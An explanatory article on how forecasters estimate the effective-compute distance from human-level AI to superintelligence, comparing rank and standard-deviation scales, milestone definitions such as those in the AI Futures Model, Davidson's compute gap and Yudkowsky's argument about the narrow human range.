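# The effective-compute distance from human-level AI to superintelligence

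## What the distance is and why forecasts need it

The effective-compute distance from human-level AI to superintelligence is the amount of progress needed to go from AI that matches the best human experts to AI that is far better than them at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters express it as a multiple of training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Nobody knows the distance, but forecasters need an estimate to model AI takeoff because the time AI takes to get from the lower level to the higher depends on it.

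Suppose an AI company has systems that do research as well as its best people, from picking projects to interpreting results. The company could send home all but five or ten of its researchers and, after a short adjustment, progress would slow by less than 5%. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, uses this as its test of full automation. Now suppose someone asks a forecaster how long it will be before these systems are superintelligent.

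A forecaster can find out how fast a company's AI models are improving, but to estimate when the company might reach superintelligence, she also needs to know how much improvement that would take. If it takes ten times the effective compute of current systems, the company may get there in months. If it takes a billion times as much, it may need decades, or it may run out of chips, money and ideas first. A government or a safety team would plan very differently for those two cases.

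### The terms and the formula

A company can improve a model by using more physical compute for training or by finding a better training method. Effective compute puts both on one scale. It is the training compute that a fixed, older method would need to match a given model's performance. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute that the old one did for the same performance, a training run with the new method has ten times as much effective compute as physical compute. If the company also uses ten times as much physical compute for the run, its effective compute goes up a hundredfold.

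An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase, so three OOMs are a factor of a thousand and six are a factor of a million. OOMs are convenient because you can combine factors by adding their OOMs instead of multiplying. In the example above, the method and the chips each contributed one OOM, for a total of two.

Ability also needs a unit, and most of this work uses the standard deviation (SD), which measures spread in a human population. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, a person 1 SD above the median outperforms 84% of the population, and a person 2 SDs above outperforms about 98%. In a profession of two million people, the best practitioner is about 5 SDs above the median. Ranking ahead of 98% of researchers is easier to define than being twice as able as another researcher. SDs beyond the best living person need some further definition, but the arithmetic is the same.

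Takeoff is the passage from one capability milestone to a much higher one, and takeoff duration is the calendar time this takes. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the milestones are human-level AI and superintelligence. Other authors measure from an earlier milestone.

The last term is the exchange rate, the number of human SDs of ability that AI gains per OOM of effective compute. With it, the forecaster's problem comes down to two divisions:

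> Distance (OOMs) = ability gap (SDs) ÷ exchange rate (SDs per OOM)
>
> Duration (years) = distance (OOMs) ÷ speed (OOMs per year)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that superintelligence lies 6 SDs above the company's current systems and each OOM of effective compute improves those systems by 2 SDs. The distance is then 6 ÷ 2 = 3 OOMs, a thousandfold increase. If effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, the company would reach superintelligence in three years.

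If each OOM adds 1 SD instead of 2, the distance becomes 6 OOMs and takes six years to cover. Halving the gain per OOM delays the date as much as halving the speed would. The compute requirement grows far more than the duration does, from a thousand times the starting amount to a million times.

The second division comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson approximates takeoff time as distance divided by average speed. In his simplest illustration, a distance of 4 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year takes eight years. He uses an average because AI that helps with research should raise the speed along the way, and fuller models simulate that feedback. His 4 OOMs also cover an earlier range, from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. That range ends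 at about the point where the company in the example begins.

Davidson offers only a brief guess that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year. His main reason is that human-level AI would multiply the research effort going into software more than tenfold, and the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year. If tenfold effort meant a tenfold pace, a year would bring ten doublings, or about 3 OOMs. That may be enough, but a reader who thinks superintelligence lies 8 OOMs beyond human-level AI could accept everything Davidson claims about speed and still reject his conclusion.

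A Redwood Research essay runs the calculation in the other direction. It starts from its author's median guess of 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after full automation, and considers how much ability those 6 OOMs would add. This requires multiplying by the exchange rate, whereas the forecaster above divided by it. Both calculations need the exchange rate to convert between research progress and ability.

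### Why the calculation goes through compute

Multiplying the exchange rate by the speed cancels out compute and leaves SDs per year. A forecaster could therefore ignore compute and estimate how quickly AI has been moving up the range of human ability. Some forecasters do something close to this. The *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, then adjusts for how much AI would speed up the work. Redwood Research tries a similar method, with years of ordinary AI progress as the unit.

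One advantage of going through effective compute is that the pace of research will probably change a great deal once AI does the research, so last year's SDs per year would be a poor guide to next year's. Splitting that rate into OOMs per year and SDs per OOM lets the forecaster raise the first and hold the second fixed. The assumption that SDs per OOM stays fixed could be wrong, because an OOM of effective compute that automated researchers gain through new algorithms may not add as much ability as an OOM from larger training runs. Still, it is a more modest assumption than supposing that neither rate changes.

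The other, practical advantage is that much of the available evidence can be measured in compute but not usefully in calendar time. For example, we can roughly compare two human brains in terms of compute, but nobody can express the difference between them in years of progress at an AI company.

### Why current data do not fix the number

The speed is the easiest input to observe, at least for now. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year, and they call that conservative. The size of the ability gap depends partly on where each author sets the bar for superintelligence. The exchange rate between compute and ability is an empirical question, but nobody has observed it above human level, where the forecast needs it. Genewein and colleagues similarly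 divide the general problem into how much compute there will be and how it will turn into capability. They find the first part tractable and the second "hard to answer".

Measuring the distance directly would require knowing the effective compute of two systems, one that just matches top experts across virtually all cognitive tasks and one that far exceeds them. No known system far exceeds top experts across that range, and as of late 2026 it is doubtful that any matches them.

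Companies are trying to build it. OpenAI, for example, says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. According to company records described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, its researchers gave coding agents longer and more complex tasks at every stage of AI research between January and August 2026, but the agents still rarely did high-level planning. Planning is a large part of what the top researchers in the opening example do, so AI had not yet reached the forecaster's starting point.

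The abilities of present systems are also very uneven. This is commonly called "jagged intelligence", a term The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* credits to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* gives an example from models of 2025 and early 2026. A version of Google's Gemini earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for humans.

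Newer models avoid many failures of that kind, and their unevenness has become harder to describe. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of hard projects and wrote up the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that people can do on a computer, and answered "almost". For an original research paper, Fable found a good question, public data and a clever design, and produced work better than Mollick would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it also produced 182 pages, because it responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. It also built an accurate teaching website, which was joyless until Mollick complained. The fixes took minutes, but Fable had not identified the problems itself.

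One professor's trials are not a benchmark, but they suggest that the remaining weakness is in judgment. That matters here because much of what makes a top researcher is choosing what to investigate and knowing what to drop. Mollick's bar of most experts at most tasks is also much lower than a bar of top experts at virtually all tasks.

Even if the systems were better, their uneven abilities would make the distance hard to measure precisely. A person who excels at one kind of intellectual work tends to be good at others, so a single position on a human scale describes people fairly well. AI passes the best humans at different tasks at different times. By the time it matches them at its weakest important task, it will be far ahead of them at many others, as both Genewein and colleagues and Redwood Research expect. The starting point is therefore a wide range, and a forecaster who sets it by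 AI's ability in mathematics will get a different number from one who sets it by research planning.

Superhuman ability is also hard to test. A percentile score on an exam for humans can't measure performance above that of the best human candidate, and a perfect score on a question set doesn't show how much harder the questions could get before the model failed. Genewein and colleagues consider measuring general intelligence beyond human level with any finite, practical benchmark an unsolved problem. So even a company that had built the second system might struggle to show how far it surpassed human experts.

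The remaining method is to extrapolate from the human range. A forecaster can look at the gains from an OOM of effective compute within that range and assume that the gains above it will be about the same. Redwood Research points out that returns to ability might stay high up to the level of the best humans and then diminish sharply, which data from within the human range would not show.

Published forecasts reflect this uncertainty. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress from a forecasting group, some runs go from fully automated AI research to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence comes only once more compute is available. The group says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, trusts the model less on takeoff speed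 than on the date of automation, and doesn't trust it very much on either.

### The five anchors

Nobody can measure the distance directly, so modelers estimate it from anchors, which are observed quantities that stand in for ones nobody can observe. Five kinds of anchor recur in this literature, and each must be converted to give a figure in standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude (OOM) or in OOMs.

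- The human range is the span of ability between weak and outstanding people at a task, and if only a little compute separates the two, a little more might carry AI well past the best of them.
- Brain size treats a larger brain as a larger computer, and compares differences in volume with differences in cognitive ability, either among people or between primate species.
- The spread among experts is the difference in output between ordinary and outstanding members of a profession, which indicates how much an extra SD is worth near the top.
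- Game-playing programs have gone from beginner level to well beyond the world champion in chess and Go, so their records cover both sides of the human maximum.
- Language model generations have taken exams that people also take, which lets a modeler set the rise in human percentile from one model to the next against the growth in effective compute.

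## Scales for ability above the best human

Ranks and standard deviations both describe where someone stands among other people, so neither has an obvious meaning for an AI that outperforms everyone. To estimate how far superintelligence is above the best human, a forecaster has to extend the scale, and the estimate depends heavily on how she does it.

### Rank order and the many Earths

Ryan Greenblatt's June 2025 essay for Redwood Research starts with rank because it is easy to understand. He guesses that each OOM of effective compute improves an AI's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20, on top of some gains in speed and number of copies. An AI as good as the 2,000th best software engineer would be as good as the 100th best after one more OOM and the 5th best after two. He thinks the factor stays about the same throughout roughly the top quarter of humans.

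The next OOM would take this AI from 5th place to "place one quarter", meaning as good as the best software engineer among four Earths. Greenblatt extends the ranking this way by imagining many Earths, each with its own software engineers. The best engineer among ten Earths is better than the best on one Earth by about as much as our best engineer is better than our 10th best.

Greenblatt assumes that an AI that has just automated AI research is about as good as the 10th best human in that field and, after some time to adapt, the 100th best in similar fields. His 6 OOMs for the following year would improve its rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million. In the similar fields, a factor of 100 would take the AI to first place, and the remaining factor of 640,000 would make it comparable to the best person from 640,000 Earths.

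### Standard deviations on a normal curve

Greenblatt prefers another scale, SDs within a profession, and assumes that ability there follows a normal curve. He estimates a gain of 1.2 SDs per OOM, mostly because recent language models gained about 1 SD per OOM on human tests. He means this figure to be less exact than it looks, and describes his view as a bit above 1 SD, with "huge error bars".

The table extends his example of a profession with two million members.

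| SDs above the median | Standing in the profession | Approximate improvement in rank over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th | – |
| 1 | 317,000th | 3 times |
| 2 | 45,500th | 7 times |
| 3 | 2,700th | 17 times |
| 4 | 63rd | 43 times |
| 5 | just above the best person (best of about 2 Earths) | 110 times |
| 6 | best of about 500 Earths | 300 times |
| 7 | best of about 400,000 Earths | 800 times |

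On this scale, Greenblatt starts the AI half an SD below the best humans in AI research and 1 SD below them in other fields. Six OOMs add 7.2 SDs, which puts the AI about 6 SDs above the best human, or 11 above the median. He suggests picturing 6 SDs as the distance from the median professional to the best in the world, plus another SD.

### Why the two scales diverge

Both calculations start from nearly the same AI and add the same 6 OOMs. According to the table, the best person from 640,000 Earths is just over 7 SDs above the median. But the SD calculation ends at 11 SDs, and finding a person that far above the median would take more than two billion trillion Earths.

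The two models differ because each further SD is a bigger improvement in rank than the one before, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Under the rank model, every OOM improves rank by the same factor of 20, so it adds fewer SDs as the AI gets better. Going from 4 to 5 SDs takes about 1.6 OOMs, and going from 6 to 7 takes 2.2. Under the SD model, every OOM adds 1.2 SDs, so each of those steps takes about 0.8 OOMs, and the improvement in rank per OOM keeps growing.

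In symbols, let *x* be the number of OOMs past the point where the AI matches the median person, and let *a* and *b* be constants. The share of people who outperform the AI is then roughly:

> Rank model: 10^(−*ax*)
>
> SD model: 10^(−(*bx*)²)

The rank model has an exponential tail, and the SD model has a Gaussian tail. If one person in a thousand still outperforms the AI, doubling *x* cuts that to one in a million with an exponential tail and about one in three billion with a Gaussian tail. Greenblatt points out that a forecaster could assume other tails, so these two models don't bound the possibilities.

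### Choosing between them

Greenblatt thinks rank may work better around the level of top humans and SDs work better beyond it. Near the top of the human range, the SD model predicts faster AI progress than he would expect from how long AI has historically taken to cross that range. Above the best human, he thinks the rank model predicts much too little progress. For example, the best Go program we could now build with a very large training run might be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the first program to beat the best human, and he expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

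The Go example is weaker than it looks, because at a factor of 20 per OOM, a program would match the best player from a billion Earths after about 7 OOMs, which is within Greenblatt's range. The rank model fails only if the true distance is near the low end of that range, or if the program would beat the best player from far more than a billion Earths. Greenblatt suspects the program would, and thinks perhaps no number of Earths would produce a good enough player. He may well be right, but he offers no measurement to support this judgment.

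Suppose a forecaster follows his advice literally and uses rank up to first place, then SDs. Starting from 100th place, the AI needs 1.5 OOMs to reach first. The remaining 4.5 OOMs put it 5.4 SDs above the best human, compared with about 6 SDs when SDs are used throughout. The choice of scale within the human range therefore hardly matters here, and nearly all the disagreement comes from what happens above the best human.

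### The gap between the median and the best

A forecaster can also use the gap in ability between an ordinary professional and the best one as a unit, since people already have some feel for its size. She then counts how many of these units separate the AI from the best human.

Greenblatt tries this with an AI company. He places its median employee 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and its few best researchers 4.5 SDs above it, a gap of 3 SDs. If AI took two years to cross that gap, and automated research then produced five years of ordinary progress in one year, the AI would gain 2.5 times the gap in that year, or 7.5 SDs. This is close to the 7.2 SDs he got from compute, but the agreement isn't much evidence, because he picked the two years for illustration.

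The result also depends on how fast research was moving while AI crossed the gap. In another of his examples, AI crosses the gap in one year, but research is already running at three times the old pace. The gap then represents three years of progress at the old pace, so another five years' worth would add only 1.7 gaps, or about 5 SDs.

One advantage of this unit is that it doesn't require standard deviations. A forecaster can take how much more the best researcher gets out of the company's computers than the median researcher does, and extend that measure directly. She still has to assume that it keeps rising smoothly past the best person.

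The AI Futures Project sets its bar for superintelligence at AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. It measures these distances in standard deviations, using a version of the many Earths thought experiment. It imagines sampling endlessly from whatever process produced the relevant people, finds the AI's percentile in that sample, and converts that percentile to standard deviations on a normal curve.

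The gap depends on whom you compare. Twice Greenblatt's company gap is 6 SDs, which would take 5 OOMs at his exchange rate. In the profession of two million, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so twice the gap is 10 SDs, or more than 8 OOMs. A larger profession will usually have a better top performer because it has more members, which raises the level AI must reach.

The AI Futures Project deals with this by defining its "median professional" as the median among everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, if all of them had trained for the job. This keeps the standard consistent across professions, but nobody can observe such a population, so the group has to guess how far its median falls below the best people.

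### What the scales take for granted

The normal curve comes partly from how people score tests. Publishers of IQ tests give the test to a sample of people, rank them, and assign scores that fit a normal curve. A different curve could spread out the top scorers or squeeze them together without changing anyone's rank. The AI Futures Project's conversion from percentiles works the same way.

This does little harm within the human range, where an SD is just another way of expressing a rank. It becomes a problem when forecasters assume that AI will keep gaining the same number of SDs per OOM, because the scoring method gives no reason to expect that. There is also little data near the top. In a sample of 3,000 people, only about four would be more than 3 SDs above the median and almost certainly none would be more than 5, so the far end of the curve is mostly extrapolation even for humans.

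The size of an SD also depends on the population. Greenblatt acknowledges that he estimates SDs within a profession partly from tests such as the SAT, whose SDs describe a much broader population. Demanding professions are highly selective, so their members probably differ less from one another on such tests than the public does. If they differ half as much, 1 SD among the public is 2 SDs within the profession. An exchange rate of 1.2 would then become 2.4, and the estimated distance to superintelligence would halve.

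Professionals also differ in experience and judgment, which the SAT doesn't measure, and that has the opposite effect. Greenblatt doesn't think the mismatch matters much next to his other sources of error. He may be right, since those errors are large, but the mismatch could still make a factor-of-two difference when comparing estimates from different populations.

Rank has a similar problem, because a single factor may not suit every skill. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a scale of this kind for test questions. A question's level depends on how many people you would need to sample to be fairly sure that one of them answers it correctly. Level 3 corresponds to about a thousand people and level 5, the highest numbered level, to 100,000. Each level was meant to be about ten times as selective as the one below, whatever the skill.

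Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against results from five sets of human tests. The test-takers were not a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers had language models estimate how the whole world would have done. They then calculated how many times more selective each level was than the one below. The factor was about 32 for questions whose main difficulty was the volume of material, about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge. It was close to 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning, so higher-level questions in those areas were hardly more selective than lower-level ones.

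Some of that variation probably comes from badly drawn levels or poor estimates. When Romero and colleagues had language models predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, the typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests but 12 to 16 on an international school test. They also measured steps in difficulty, not OOMs of compute, so the study doesn't test Greenblatt's factor of 20 directly. Still, it makes me doubt that one factor could hold across whole professions, which draw on many of these skills at once.

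Biology sets another limit. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably stops around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, at least without aggressive genetic engineering, but his AI reaches 11. Adding more Earths wouldn't produce a person at that level, because everyone on them would still have a human brain. The AI Futures Project's conversion also has trouble beyond the limit, because an AI there would outperform every person in the imagined sample, and no finite number of SDs corresponds to outperforming 100% of people.

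Greenblatt avoids this problem by not taking the Earths literally. He supposes that an underlying factor causes differences in human ability, that this factor is normally distributed, and that more effective compute can raise it further than biology allows. The arithmetic then still works, but 11 SDs is no longer a comparison with any possible person.

Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence not with a single exceptional person but with large, well-coordinated groups of experts, who can divide up a problem in a way that the best person from a million Earths, working alone, cannot. They support this comparison with a theoretical scale, the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. The score doesn't depend on human ability, so it has no gap or ceiling at the best human.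 But they use it only as an informal guide, and it doesn't give forecasters a number of OOMs.

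## Where human level ends and superintelligence begins

Forecasters who agree on the exchange rate can still disagree about the distance, because they often measure it between different points. Forecasters do not even agree on how capable an AI must be to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the term for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Genewein and colleagues use it for AI about as capable as the median person.

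If the best member of a profession is 5 SDs above the median, these two starting points are about 5 SDs apart, or roughly 4 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM. So a forecaster who uses someone else's estimate of the distance "from AGI to superintelligence" without checking where it starts could be wrong by a factor of about ten thousand in compute.

### The milestones in the AI Futures Model

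The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has unusually precise endpoints. AI Futures Project tracks five milestones and defines each by what the AI could do if it were placed in the present day.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | With 5% of an AI project's compute, it replaces the whole coding staff and the project goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | It meets the AC standard and, with 1% of the compute, has research taste as good as if every researcher on the project were as skilled as the top one. |
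| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | It exceeds the project's top researcher by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one. |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | It could do those jobs at a level that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. |

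Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AC can build any experiment a human researcher asks for, but people may still have to decide which experiments are worth running. With a SAR, people are no longer needed for those decisions.

AC, SAR and SIAR cover only AI research, while TED-AI and ASI cover nearly everything people do at a computer. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of those jobs using half of the country's AI compute. It doesn't have to take over all of them at once, so a shortage of chips wouldn't disqualify an AI that had the ability.

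A forecaster can reasonably measure the distance to superintelligence from either SAR or TED-AI. SAR is the natural choice for studying how AI research speeds itself up, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts at about that level, with AI that has already automated AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it presents its model as a forecast of when AC or SAR arrives, not of the takeoff that follows.

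The same term can also mean different things in different forecasts. In the April 2025 takeoff forecast for AI 2027, a SAR had to match the best human researcher while working 30 times as fast and running 30 times as many copies. The December model drops the speed and copy requirements, so a SAR can now arrive earlier and be further from superintelligence.

### Twice the gap in standard deviations

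The definition of ASI turns into a short formula. Put the median professional at zero and let *t* be the number of SDs by which the best human exceeds the median. Then:

> ASI's lead over the best human = 2*t*
>
> ASI's lead over the median = 3*t*

The answer therefore depends on *t*. In the profession of two million, *t* is about 5, so ASI is 15 SDs above the median and 10 above the best person. In the AI Futures Model, a top researcher is someone at the 99.9th percentile, which makes *t* about 3.1. The same rule then puts ASI 9.3 SDs above the median and 6.2 above that researcher.

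The table adds a smaller and a larger population, and converts the lead over the best human to OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM.

| The best human is one in | Best human's lead over the median (SDs) | ASI's lead over the median (SDs) | ASI's lead over the best human (SDs) | Distance from the best human to ASI (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 2 million | 5 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
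| 100 million | 5.6 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 9 |

The assumptions about AI are the same in every row. A year after full automation, Greenblatt's AI is about 6 SDs above the best human. That is just short of superintelligence if the best human is one in a thousand, but only 60% of the way there if the best human is one in two million.

SIAR is compared with the researchers at one AI project, so the row for 1,000 people is about right. ASI is compared with the whole SAT-taking population, many millions of people, so the lower rows fit better. A forecaster who uses 3.1 SDs for both milestones will probably set the ASI threshold too low.

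The difference may be larger than it appears in the table, because an SD among the staff of an AI company is probably a smaller step in ability than an SD among people who took the SAT. If a company SD is half as large and Greenblatt's rate applies to the broader population, a lead of 6.2 company SDs would take under 3 OOMs instead of 5.

The factor of two is a choice, and no known change in what AI can do happens at that point. If a forecaster required only one gap beyond the best human, every distance in the last column would halve. Someone who calls an AI superintelligent as soon as it clearly beats the best people might put the distance at only an OOM or two. Forecasters who differ only in where they set the threshold could easily seem to disagree about how AI will develop if they reported only the number of OOMs.

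Doubling the gap between researchers also requires choosing how to measure it. In the April 2025 forecast, the group measured it by the value of the researchers' labor, on a logarithmic scale. If the top researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings. Twice that gap is four doublings, so a SIAR's work would be worth 16 times the top researcher's.

The April and December standards agree only if each additional SD multiplies the value of a person's work by the same factor. The December model roughly assumes this for research taste, up to a ceiling. If the factor shrank with each additional SD, an AI could meet the December standard with work worth much less than the April standard requires.

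### Superintelligence compared with groups of experts

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to finish in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the AI would have to outperform 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues set this limit because better tools make people more capable, so the standard for superintelligence would otherwise keep rising. Without it, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and no AI could then count as superintelligent by outperforming them.

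This bar doesn't convert to SDs, because no known formula gives the individual ability that would make up for a large group's division of labor. An AI 15 SDs above the median might still fail if its company could run only a few copies. A less able AI might pass with millions of copies, since Genewein and colleagues allow a collective that large to count as a single ASI. The distance to their ASI therefore depends on the compute available to run AI as well as the effective compute used to train it.

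They also consider a human obsolescence standard, under which an AI is superintelligent if help from a large group of people would make virtually no difference to its performance. They reject this partly because it could be a much higher bar. People might still improve a very capable AI's performance long after the AI had surpassed any group working without it.

Genewein and colleagues also start from a lower point than the AI Futures Project does. They say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would fall between their AGI and their ASI, so a system that had just reached TED-AI would already be partway through their interval. That interval includes the progress from the median person to the best experts, which the AI Futures Project counts as coming before TED-AI.

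None of this is a mistake, because the report is about the routes AI might take beyond human level, and exact thresholds don't matter much for that. But a forecaster shouldn't assume that a distance measured from SAR or TED-AI spans the same range of capability.

### Davidson's gap covers an earlier stretch

The 4 OOMs in Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy cover an earlier stretch than the distances above, from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that matches human professionals at all of them. Davidson calls this the effective FLOP gap, after the floating-point operations that computers perform in training.

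AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would profit from adapting their work to use it and could do so within a year. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as automated driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

One of Davidson's arguments compares the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs. Evidence from brain sizes suggests about 2, and he settles on 4 overall, with anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes the estimate as a distribution between 1 and 9 OOMs that is densest around 4.

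The 9 comes from an upper bound. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations. He didn't think 10²⁷ would be enough for AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks, so the gap between the two had to be less than 9 OOMs. He could set this limit because he had a floor from existing systems and a ceiling from his AGI estimate. There is no similar ceiling for superintelligence, so we can't use his bound to estimate how far it lies beyond human level.

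Davidson's endpoint is also slightly lower than TED-AI. Matching a human professional at every task is easier than matching the top expert at every task, and in the profession of two million the difference could be as much as 5 SDs. The difference would probably be smaller for most tasks, because an AI that had just reached professional level at its weakest task would already be well past that level at many others. Still, adding Davidson's 4 OOMs to a distance that starts at TED-AI could leave out some of the progress between the two levels.

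### Uneven ability and the starting point

Because AI's abilities are uneven, even the order and spacing of the milestones are uncertain. In the April 2025 forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or very close to one. One reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard to automate, and vice versa. They thought people were generally bad at guessing which skills would be harder for AI, so it might gain research taste along with coding ability.

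A similar problem arises between SAR and TED-AI, because an AI that outperforms every AI researcher might still be worse than a good lawyer at law. The AI Futures Model has a separate parameter for this, the number of jumps in research ability beyond SAR that an AI must make before it matches top experts at virtually everything else. Each jump is as large as the gap between the median researcher and the top one. The parameter's value is a rough guess, and the AI Futures Project calls its whole translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

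A SIAR is by definition two jumps above a SAR. If the parameter is zero, AI reaches TED-AI at the same time as SAR. If it is one, TED-AI comes halfway between SAR and SIAR, and if it is two, TED-AI and SIAR arrive together.

Suppose that every jump is 3.1 SDs and that general ability keeps pace with research ability after TED-AI. ASI is two jumps beyond the best humans, so the whole distance from SAR to ASI is two jumps (6.2 SDs) if the parameter is zero and four jumps (12.4 SDs) if it is two. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, that is about 5 or 10 OOMs. The difference comes entirely from the parameter, which is a guess about how far other skills lag behind AI research.

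Greenblatt's assumptions put him near the low end. He assumes that the AI's standing in similar fields is only half a standard deviation, or about a sixth of a jump, below its standing in AI research. So small a gap seems plausible for fields such as software and mathematics, but he gives less reason to expect it in work that has little in common with AI research.

After TED-AI, the distance to superintelligence still depends on which skill is measured. An AI whose weakest important skill is research planning might have just matched the best human planner, at 5 SDs above the median, when it is already at 12 SDs in mathematics. If the bar for superintelligence is 15 SDs, the AI has 3 SDs to go in mathematics and 10 in planning. At the same exchange rate, that is 2.5 OOMs for mathematics and about 8 for planning.

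The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI covers virtually all cognitive tasks, so planning determines when this AI qualifies. But a government worried about a particular danger, such as AI that can break into computer networks, may care more about when AI becomes superintelligent at that one skill. That could happen well before the AI is superintelligent overall, and perhaps before it has matched top experts at everything else.

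## The argument that human ability spans a narrow range

The AI Futures Project uses the gap between the median professional and the best human to set its threshold for superintelligence, so the distance in OOMs depends on how much effective compute it takes to cross that gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that it takes very little.

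In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says that people usually picture intelligence on a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal socially only with other people. For thinking about AI, he recommends a scale on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein belong close together because their brains have the same parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either.

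That essay makes no claim about how fast AI will move along the scale. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expects that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will be harder than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with hypothetical dates in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

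### The premises

The full argument needs three premises:

1. People have nearly the same brain design, and the brains of chimpanzees and mice differ from it much more.
2. The closer two brains are in design, the less work it takes to improve an AI from the ability of one to the ability of the other.
3. AI developers work at a steady enough pace that less work means less time.

The first premise is plausible, although Yudkowsky's examples don't establish it. He lists the prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum as parts that Einstein and the village idiot share, but a commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have them too. Humans also share more than 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees. If such a small genetic difference can separate a physicist from a chimpanzee, we can't judge how far apart two minds are from a list of shared parts or genes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*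 (Yudkowsky 2013) attributes most of the human advantage over chimpanzees to better mental algorithms, which would be a difference in design, but nobody knows how to measure the distance between two brains' algorithms.

The third premise could fail if AI research sped up or slowed down along the way. That would change how long the crossing takes but not how many OOMs it covers.

The argument depends on its second premise, the only one that connects brains to the work of AI developers. Without it, someone could accept that Einstein's brain was almost the same as everyone else's and still expect AI to need decades to get from average human ability to Einstein's.

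The argument also assumes that animals, people and machines can be ranked on a single line. The paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects this linear model, partly because an AI can have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Such an AI would not pass the village idiot's level on a single date.

### Measuring distance by the work of building a machine

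AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky in *The range of human intelligence*. The reply distinguishes the range in performance, meaning how well people do at tasks, from the range in development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that does as well as they do.

AI Impacts is mainly interested in development effort, because the dispute is about the pace of AI. Neither brain anatomy nor test scores directly measure how much work separates two levels of machine ability. AI Impacts uses no formal unit for this work, but compares the distance between two people with the distance from a mouse to a human, for example, or from a rock to a mouse. Effective compute is one way to quantify that work.

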